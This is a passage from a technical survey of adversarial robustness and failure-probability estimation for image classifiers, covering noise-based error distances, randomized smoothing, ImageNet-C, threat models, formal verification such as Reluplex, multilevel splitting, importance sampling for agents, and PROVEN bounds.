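In these results, the distance to the boundary predicts how much noise a classifier tolerates. Conversely, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, inferred the distance to the nearest error from the failure rate under noise.

Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in an image. The part of the noise that points along $w$ is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions there are. A linear classifier fails when that part exceeds the distance $r$ to the boundary. With $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$, the failure probability is $p = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, and therefore

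$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Ford and colleagues write this as $d = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $d$ is the distance and $\mu$ is the error rate. In their example, a linear classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions it would be only 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than most of the noisy copies.

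The formula also implies that lowering the failure rate helps little against an attacker, as the table shows for a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$.

| Failure probability $p$ under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 0.37 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 0.48 | 12 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.60 | 9 |

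Cutting the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error, and confirming the lower rate would take millions of tests. Ford and colleagues calculated that even under very heavy noise, with $\sigma = 0.6$, the failure rate would have to fall below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest error was more than 5 away.

They then checked the formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network failed 1% of the time and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images fell close to the line for a linear classifier. The networks' adversarial examples were about as close as expected, given how often the networks failed under noise.

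For individual images, the distance to the nearest error could still differ widely from the formula's prediction. Noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made an ImageNet network label one photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is about 0.25 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

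### What holds for every classifier

Part of the connection follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the network. Among all sets of points that the noise hits with the same probability, the region on one side of a plane has the fewest noisy points close to it. Therefore, if a network misclassifies noisy copies of an image with probability $p$ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error.

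In the CIFAR-10 example, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, even if the classifier is not linear. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that all five were already close to the limit. To move their errors much further from noisy images, the networks would have had to fail less often under noise.

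The theorem concerns noisy images, though, and most attacks start from clean ones. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the length of the noise hardly varies, so this classifier would fail about 1% of the time and a typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error. A failure rate under noise therefore indicates errors near the clean image only if the boundary is nearly flat, which researchers have to test by experiment.

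The experiments mostly supported a shared cause for errors under noise and errors under attack. In two-dimensional slices, both kinds of error often lay in the same region, behind the same nearly straight boundary. Moving this boundary away from the image should therefore reduce both. Ford and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, both in networks they trained with noise and in an adversarially trained network.

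The correct labels of natural photographs can be debatable. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided this problem by training a network to tell whether curves in generated images crossed themselves, which a program could compute. After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75% accurate, but an attack that made barely visible changes to the images cut its accuracy to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the attack over 90% less effective. Most of the remaining errors were on curves close to the true boundary between the two classes, which people also found hard.

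One counterexample is a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, which withstood attacks limited to small changes under the maximum norm. It seems to have done so by pushing each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but makes the decision boundary far from flat. When Ford and colleagues turned random pixels black, this network was right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network.

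### Turning a probability into a guarantee

The same arithmetic can produce a worst-case guarantee if one changes the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each, and returns the most common label. The base classifier and this vote together form a new, "smoothed" classifier.

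Suppose the base classifier returns label A on noisy copies of $x$ with probability $p_A$, above one half. An attacker now shifts the image by $\delta$. Since nobody knows the shape of the base classifier's boundary, Cohen and colleagues asked which shape would be worst: of all classifiers that return A with probability $p_A$ around $x$, which returns it least often around $x + \delta$? The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the shift. Its probability of returning A drops to

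$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, and A keeps winning the vote, as long as the shift is shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $p = 1 - p_A$, this radius equals Ford and colleagues' distance to the nearest error of a linear classifier. The smoothed classifier cannot change its answer within this radius, whatever the base classifier is. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only $p_A$ is known.

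Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the guarantee rests on sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise give no answer.

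The confidence bound limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. With 100,000 copies, the upper bound on the failure probability is then about 7 in 100,000, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With a million copies, the radius would be only about 4.4σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using one that was 44% accurate without an attack. Even a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a thousand pixel values by only 8 steps out of 255 each. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute, so they tested 500 images. Other certification methods of the time did not work on networks this large.

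The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. Smoothing outvotes a small isolated error, such as that of the pinhole classifier, but the error remains for anyone who runs the base classifier alone. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. An attacker who cannot change the winning label may still bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system declines to answer.

### Fog, blur and compression

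Gaussian noise is easier to analyze mathematically, but fog and dirty lenses also degrade camera images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test for such conditions. They applied 15 computer-generated corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure how well a network performs under conditions absent from its training.

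Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on one scale, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the headline score averages this over the 15 corruptions. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. It shows how much the corruption adds.

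| Network | Error on clean images (%) | Mean corruption error (AlexNet = 100) | Relative corruption error (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because it made fewer errors on all images. Corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better network designs had barely changed robustness itself, although some larger and more densely connected networks were more robust.

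These scores do not measure how often a classifier fails in use, because the benchmark gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, while the definition behind it weights each one by how often it occurs in the world. The operational profile of a camera in a tunnel, for example, would give snow no weight. The scores also depend on small technical choices. Ford and colleagues found that one network was 57% accurate under the heaviest Gaussian noise when they added the noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the published files, which had also gone through JPEG compression.

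Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already defeated with stronger attacks. The defence still reduced label changes by 41% on sequences of slightly varying images. Ford and colleagues, by contrast, examined several defeated defences that gave no benefit under Gaussian noise, and proposed noise tests as an easy way to expose weak defences. The two findings are compatible if failing a noise test is a reason to suspect a defence but passing one does not rule out a successful attack.

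ImageNet-C dates from a time when researchers knew what their networks had trained on. Many later vision models learn from huge collections of web images, including many blurred and heavily compressed ones, so these corruptions may not be new to them. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weaker evidence today than it was in 2019 of how a model will handle unfamiliar conditions. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark designed for these web-scale models, with public data and code and a comparison group of human participants.

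### Who would need an invisible change?

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences against small changes, often citing security as the reason. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) asked what real attacker these defences would stop. They sorted attackers by what limits them and looked for a realistic case of each.

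| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The change must be undetectable beside the original | No compelling case found |
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch |
| The input must carry a payload | Spam or working malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

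Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. Spammers create their messages from scratch, so they have no original image to stay close to. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer's group doubted that anyone should accept more errors on ordinary signs in exchange for resistance to tiny changes.

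They also objected to the norm ball as a model of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet it changes most pixel values and usually puts the image far outside the ball. Other images at the same distance from the original look clearly different.

This criticism is strong against defences that protect only a small norm ball, but weaker against worst-case testing in general, because four of the five rows in the table involve real attackers who adapt. Several research groups had tried to detect adversarial examples by their statistical traces, but the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated many of these detectors with attacks designed to evade them. Gilmer and colleagues themselves explain that once an attack depends on the defender's model, no fixed distribution describes the incoming inputs. A failure probability measured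 on past inputs then gives no bound on the failure probability for future ones. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, since Szegedy and colleagues had shown that changes made to fool one network can also fool another.

Carlini also co-authored Ford and colleagues' paper, which argues that errors under random corruption are already a security problem. An attacker who can keep submitting noisy copies of an image can succeed without a clever method. If the classifier fails on 1% of the copies, success takes about 100 tries on average. At a failure rate of one in a million, it takes about a million tries, which an automated attacker may be able to make if nothing limits the number of attempts.

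## From yes-or-no verification to a failure probability, 2018 to 2019

Neither attacks nor random tests can show that a classifier never fails. Formal verification tries to prove that a network's outputs have a desired property for every input in a given set, such as a norm ball. The verifier produces either a proof or a counterexample. By 2018 several research groups could do this for networks of practical interest. But Webb and colleagues argued that a yes-or-no answer was often the wrong thing to compute, and they set out to estimate the probability of failure instead.

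### How a proof covers infinitely many inputs

Most exact verifiers of the time relied on the structure of ReLU networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive ("on") or zero otherwise ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a fast standard technique, can find its worst output over a cube of inputs. But a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

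In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip most of the on-off cases. Their program searches for a counterexample by giving every unit a trial value, temporarily letting some units break the on-off rule, and repairing them one at a time. It splits the problem into one case with a unit on and another with it off only after repairing that unit five times. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance of the problem in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

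Reluplex was tested on 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The networks were meant to replace a table of more than two gigabytes that lists the best manoeuvre for each situation. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot exclude a failure between the tested points. In about 110 hours of computing, Reluplex proved for 41 of the networks that the output for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It ran out of time on the other four. While checking a different property, it found an input for which one network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

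Rounding weakens these proofs slightly. The program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result.

### What the answer leaves out and what it costs

Webb and colleagues saw two drawbacks in yes-or-no verification. It gives the same answer whether failures fill half the ball or only a small part of it. And when no counterexample exists, proving that can take too long for networks of useful size.

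The aircraft networks illustrate the first complaint. Reluplex found violations of one property in 35 of them, and engineers then judged the behaviour acceptable. The counterexamples did not show how often an aircraft would meet such a situation.

Verifiers can, however, measure robustness by degree. Repeating a proof for balls of different sizes gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which Katz and colleagues placed between 0.025 and 0.05 for one aircraft input. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a verifier can also report the margin by which a property holds. Neither number measures how common failures are. Even if the pinhole and strip classifiers' nearest errors were equally far away, one classifier would still fail far more often than the other under uniform noise.

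The complaint that verification took too much computation was partly out of date. On 188 properties of the aircraft networks, Reluplex settled 79% within two hours each, while the best new method from Bunel and colleagues settled 98% within one hour. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) noticed that most units never switch between on and off within a small ball around an input, so a verifier can fix those units in advance and search only over the rest. For one MNIST network, they settled every test image, finding an adversarial example within 0.1 (maximum norm) for 4.38% of the images and proving that the others had none. Projected gradient descent had found them for 4.11%, so it had missed a few.

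The same program handled a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and more than 100,000 units, and left only 0.31% of the images undecided. Webb and colleagues had written that exact methods do not scale to common image classifiers with even hundreds of inputs. But the large network had been trained with a method that makes proofs easier, and it mislabelled 73% of unaltered images. Training also affected verification time on MNIST. The network for which Tjeng and colleagues decided every image took 3.5 seconds per image, while an adversarially trained network with the same architecture took 136 seconds.

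By 2018, exact verification worked on some image classifiers, mostly those trained to be easier to verify. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) improved results on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, but still described the field as far from handling realistic networks. Researchers were still extending Reluplex to convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

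### How much risk is acceptable

Webb and colleagues base their case for a failure probability on the example of a classifier that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes a mistake, and a network large enough for the job is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. Webb and colleagues argue that showing the failure probability is below an acceptable limit is enough for that decision.

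Older fields of engineering support this, since their failure targets for airliners and reactor shutdown systems are small but not zero. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show how a limit can be set by weighing accidents against benefits. If a company decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles.

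Converting a limit for the car into a limit for one image is harder. A classifier that processes ten images a second and fails on one in a million will misread an image about once every 28 hours of driving. Whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly later images correct the mistake and on how many cars are on the road.

The probability also has to come from a realistic distribution. In their experiments, Webb and colleagues used a uniform distribution of changes over the allowed region, but few real disturbances are distributed that way. Their method accepts other distributions, but the acceptable-risk argument justifies relying on a particular failure probability only if someone has shown that the distribution resembles the conditions of use.

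Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, came to a similar position from research on checking software. They argued that requiring a constant label throughout a ball around one input is too strict where nobody is attacking, since a change that alters the label may hardly ever occur. The requirement is also too weak, because it covers only the inputs chosen for checking. Extending it to all inputs makes it useless for classifiers. Any classifier that divides a continuous range of inputs between two labels will violate it, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close.

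Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), two of whom worked on the original proposal, described the measure as a complement to worst-case testing. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives the example of a network that reads medical scans from machines that add random noise. The network withstands every small change on 80% of scans but often fails under noise on the other 20%. If it failed half the time on those, it would misread 10% of all scans. A second network that read 95% of noisy scans correctly would make half as many mistakes, even if an attacker could defeat it on many more scans.

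### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting to estimate probabilities far too small for plain random sampling. The technique, which dates from studies of particles and molecules in the 1950s, expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

The method needs a score $s$ that measures how close an altered input is to failure and reaches zero when the network fails. For a classifier, this is the margin between the best wrong label and the right one. Given levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, the failure probability is

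$$p = \Pr[s \ge L_1] \times \Pr[s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1] \times \dots \times \Pr[s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1}].$$

If each factor is about one tenth, a few thousand samples are enough to estimate it. Nobody knows in advance where the levels should go, so the algorithm sets them as it runs:

1. Draw $N$ changes from the perturbation distribution and compute the score of each altered input. Start the running estimate at 1.
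2. Set the level at the score reached by the tenth of the samples that are closest to failure. If that score is above zero, set the level at zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of samples at or above the level.
4. If the running estimate is now below a chosen threshold $P_{\min}$, stop and report zero. Otherwise, if the level is zero, stop and report the running estimate.
5. Discard the samples below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ samples again.
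6. Move each sample $M$ times by small random steps, so that the copies spread out over the region above the level. Then go back to step 2.

The moves in step 6 follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The program proposes a random step from the current change $\delta$ to a nearby change $\delta'$. If the step would take the score below the current level, the program rejects it and the sample stays where it is. Otherwise it accepts the step with probability

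$$\min\left(1, \frac{\omega(\delta')}{\omega(\delta)}\right),$$

where $\omega$ is the density of the perturbation distribution. For a uniform distribution over a norm ball, this means accepting every step that stays inside the ball and above the level. After enough moves, the samples follow the original distribution restricted to the region above the level, which is what the next factor requires. The program adjusts the length of the steps as it goes, so that it accepts roughly a quarter of them.

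This requires only running the network and reading its scores, so the tester needs no gradients and the network can have any design. Researchers later used splitting on language models too.

### Seven factors in place of one

Suppose the true failure probability is $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the tester uses 10,000 samples with 1,000 moves per level. After six levels, the running estimate is about $0.1^6$, or one in a million. About 30% of the samples that have reached the sixth level already make the network fail, so the next level is zero and the last factor is 0.3.

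The six rounds of moves take $6 \times 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 6 \times 10^7$ runs of the model. Plain random sampling would need about $3 \times 10^8$ runs, five times as many, to bring the standard error down to a tenth of $p$. If the failure were ten times rarer, splitting would need one more round of moves, or 10 million more runs, while plain sampling would need ten times as many runs as before.

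These run counts do not guarantee a 10% error for splitting. By the formula for plain sampling, a factor of one tenth estimated from $N$ independent samples has a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N$. The squared errors of the factors add up, to a close approximation. Six factors of 0.1 and one of 0.3 give

$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 9 + 0.7/0.3}{10{,}000}} \approx 7.5\%.$$

This is the error under ideal conditions. The copied samples are not independent, and Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that this dependence adds error, by an amount that depends on how well the moves spread the samples out.

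| Failure probability | Model runs for splitting | Error of splitting under ideal conditions | Model runs for plain sampling at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10^7$ | 4% | 9,900 |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^7$ | 7% | $5 \times 10^7$ |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6 \times 10^7$ | 7.5% | $3 \times 10^8$ |
| $10^{-20}$ | about $2 \times 10^8$ | 13% | $10^{22}$ |

With these settings, the two methods need the same amount of computing when the failure probability is about two in a million. For common failures, splitting wastes a great deal of computing. At a probability of $10^{-20}$, only splitting is feasible, although an error of 10%, even in the ideal case, would require about 18,000 samples per level instead of 10,000.

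### Five hundred properties with known answers

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on problems already solved with exact verifiers. They used a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. Ruediger Ehlers had introduced the network, with 500 properties to check, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Each property concerns a region around a training example. The region sizes came from a search for the largest safe region, so some regions extend barely far enough to include an error, which makes failures inside them extremely rare.

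Of the 500 properties, 172 have counterexamples. Splitting, with 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per level, found a counterexample for all 172. Plain sampling missed 8 of the rarest even with $10^{10}$ draws. The two methods' estimates agreed closely where the failure probability was above about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, high enough for plain sampling to measure it well.

Both methods also returned zero for all 328 properties without counterexamples, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because neither method can report a failure without finding one.

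A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. This overstates splitting's advantage when failures are common, because plain sampling always used the full $10^{10}$ draws. If a network fails on one input in a hundred, about 10,000 draws would have been enough. Most exact solvers were also fast, settling all of these properties in about ten seconds in the comparison by Bunel and colleagues. On this benchmark, splitting's main contribution was therefore an estimate of how common the failures were.

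The next tests used image classifiers, with input changes drawn uniformly from norm balls of different sizes. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with $5 \times 10^9$ plain draws. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, only 5 million plain draws were practical. These took an hour, while splitting took 5 to 15 minutes. The two methods again gave matching estimates wherever plain sampling could produce an estimate.

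Rarer failures had no reference value to compare with, so the only check was whether the estimate settled as the number of moves rose. This took more moves on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which has a quarter as many inputs. The CIFAR-100 test used only 300 samples, because no more fitted in memory at once. By the calculation above, the error at $10^{-20}$ would be at least 77%. An estimate this rough can still be used to tell whether a failure probability is nearer $10^{-20}$ or $10^{-10}$, but not whether one network is 20% better than another.

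### A network during robust training

The last experiment followed an MNIST network as training made it more robust. The training method, from Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), computes a simple region that contains every output the network could produce for inputs in the ball, and trains the network to keep its label throughout that region. If this succeeds for an image, the ball contains no adversarial example, but an image may still be safe when it fails, because the region also contains outputs the network can never produce.

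Webb and colleagues trained the network normally for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with this method, which targeted changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. At intervals, they estimated the failure probability around 50 test images for changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

The network already withstood nearly all changes of 0.1 before the robust training began. The training improved its resistance to changes of 0.2, but its resistance to changes of 0.3 started to fall after about 20 passes. A test limited to the ball used in training would have missed both effects. The estimates varied a lot between images, and one image was still not robust to changes of 0.1 at the end.

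They then compared the share of images with a certificate from Wong and Kolter's method against the share with an estimated failure probability below $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$. These are lower and upper bounds, respectively, on the true share of robust images. The certificates needed so much memory that the researchers could not compute them at all for changes of 0.2 or 0.3, or for changes of 0.1 in the early stages.

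Exact verification could have closed the gap in at least part of this experiment. Tjeng and colleagues had reached a definite answer for every image, in an average of 3.5 seconds, on an MNIST network with the same design and training method. They also reached one for every image on versions trained to withstand changes of 0.2 and 0.3. However, an exact answer would not have shown the more interesting result, which was how the failure probability changed during training.

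### When the samples miss a region

Splitting moves samples towards higher scores, so its accuracy depends on whether higher scores lead to the failures. Suppose the score rises gently towards a broad peak just short of failure, while a narrow ridge elsewhere leads to a real error. At the early levels, nearly all surviving samples are on the slopes of the broad peak. If the few on the ridge are lost, small random steps are unlikely to bring any back, because they would have to pass through scores below the current level. The estimated failure probability is then too low or zero.

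Statisticians call this poor mixing. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that splitting's estimates are correct on average if every new sample is an exact, independent draw from the region above the level. A limited number of moves from copied starting points only approximates such draws. Poor mixing biased Webb and colleagues' estimates for rare failures when they kept a quarter or a half of the samples at each level instead of a tenth, and only longer runs of moves reduced the bias.

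Repeating the run may not reveal the problem. In these experiments, 30 runs gave nearly identical results, which shows low variance, but they would also agree if they had all lost the same ridge. The evidence against bias is that the results match those of plain sampling, and this comparison is possible only for failures common enough for plain sampling to find.

A positive result from a splitting run is therefore more trustworthy than a result of zero. A positive result proves that an adversarial example exists, because the algorithm has found one. A result of zero means only that the running estimate fell below $P_{\min}$ before the samples reached a failure. Webb and colleagues call such a property "probably-unsatisfiable". Continuing the run would have produced an estimate below the threshold, but the true probability may be higher. Plain sampling can bound the true probability, since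 $10^{10}$ draws without a failure support a 95% upper bound of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ whatever the shape of the failure region. Methods such as *PROVEN* (2018), and several later estimators, also tried to provide guarantees for small failure probabilities.

Even a correct estimate close to zero does not show that a model is safe from a deliberate attacker. Webb and colleagues concede that when someone is choosing the inputs, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the number of counterexamples. An attacker who can follow gradients may still reach the failing inputs even if their total probability is below the threshold, or is zero because they form a surface with no volume.

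### Searching for failures and then reweighting them

Splitting also needs a score that changes gradually, but some systems provide only an outcome, such as whether a car crashed. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied two such systems, both agents trained by trial and error. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and the other kept a simulated humanoid upright from a random starting pose. A typical version of the humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, after training on fewer than 300,000. Random testing would therefore need more attempts than training did for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

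Their solution was importance sampling, which draws more samples where failures are likely and reweights them to keep the estimate correct. Let $\pi(x)$ be the natural distribution of starting conditions and $q(x)$ the distribution that the tester draws from instead. Each failure counts as $\pi(x)/q(x)$ of a failure, so one from a start that the tester drew ten times too often counts as a tenth. The average is right for any $q$ that gives every dangerous start some chance. If $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from start $x$, the error is smallest when

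$$q(x) \propto \pi(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

For example, suppose 1% of starting poses are hard, and the agent falls in one of every 100 attempts from these and one of every million from the rest. The overall failure probability is about one in 10,000. The formula assigns about half of all tests to the hard poses. A fall from a hard pose then counts as 0.02 of a failure and a fall from an easy one as 2, and the tester needs about 25 times fewer attempts than with plain sampling. Drawing poses in proportion to $f$ itself would not reduce the number of attempts, because the occasional fall from an easy pose would count as about 100 failures and make the average unstable.

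In practice nobody knows $f$, so Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict it. Because the finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often, and assumed that those failures resembled the finished agent's.

| Median or measured number of attempts | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
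| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates in the last two rows fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor reduces the work of finding a failure much more than the work of estimating the rate, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

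They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The method's weak point is that the predictor may rate dangerous starts as safe if the finished agent has a new way of failing. The tester will then rarely try those starts, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and preferring its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This does not help if the new failures are too rare for plain sampling to find.

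Each group had good reason to reject the other's technique. Uesato and colleagues could not use splitting because their agents gave no gradual score. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it works poorly when inputs have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, compared with twelve for a track in the driving test.

### Proof first, then sampling

Mangal and colleagues proposed using verification to decide where to sample. Their version of probabilistic robustness concerns pairs of inputs, $x$ and $x'$, drawn from the distribution $D$ that the network meets in use:

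$$\Pr_{x,x' \sim D}\Big(\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert \le k\,\lVert x'-x\rVert \;\Big|\; \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \delta\Big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's numerical outputs, not just its label. Among pairs of inputs within $\delta$ of each other, all but a fraction $\epsilon$ must have outputs that differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs.

Their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, one for each input of a pair. It then uses abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs without running them on every input, to enclose all the violating pairs, and possibly some harmless ones, in a set of simple shapes. The algorithm samples inside the shapes, weights the violations it finds by their probability under $D$, and compares the total with $\epsilon$.

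This would reduce the danger of missing a region, since everything outside the enclosure is proved free of violations. Inside it, the result is still an estimate, and a loose enclosure could cover most of the input space. Mangal and colleagues had not yet tested the algorithm when they published it. Close pairs of images would be very hard to generate for it, because two photographs drawn independently are almost never within a small distance of each other. They accept that $D$ is usually unknown and suggest using a standard distribution instead, but then $\epsilon$ no longer describes how often the network is unstable in use.

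## Faster estimates and firmer guarantees, 2019 to 2025

Webb and colleagues could estimate a failure probability of $10^{-20}$, but they could not say how far off the estimate might be. Later researchers tried to guarantee the accuracy of such estimates, to cut the number of model runs, or both. The firmest guarantees either need full access to the network's parameters or are of little use for very small probabilities.

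### A network between two linear functions

*PROVEN*, a method from Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues, bounds the failure probability without drawing any samples. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the label the network gives the original image minus the score of one particular wrong label. The wrong label wins when $g$ falls to zero. Several existing verifiers could already enclose $g$ between two linear functions over a norm ball:

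$$a \cdot x + b \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; a' \cdot x + b'.$$

The lines come from the individual units. Suppose that, for inputs in the ball, the weighted sum $z$ entering a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The unit's output then lies between the lines $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1/2$. The verifier replaces each unit with two such lines and carries the result through to the output.

Let $m$ be the value of the lower function at the original image, and $\gamma$ the radius of the ball under the maximum norm. The minimum of the lower function in the ball is $m - \gamma\lVert a\rVert_1$, where $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If this minimum is positive, no change within the ball can make the wrong label score higher than the correct one.

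Random noise rarely pushes every pixel in the most harmful direction, and most of the pushes cancel. Weng and colleagues measured this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its mean. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and never larger than $\gamma$, then for positive $m$

$$\Pr[g(X) \le 0] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\gamma^2\lVert a\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

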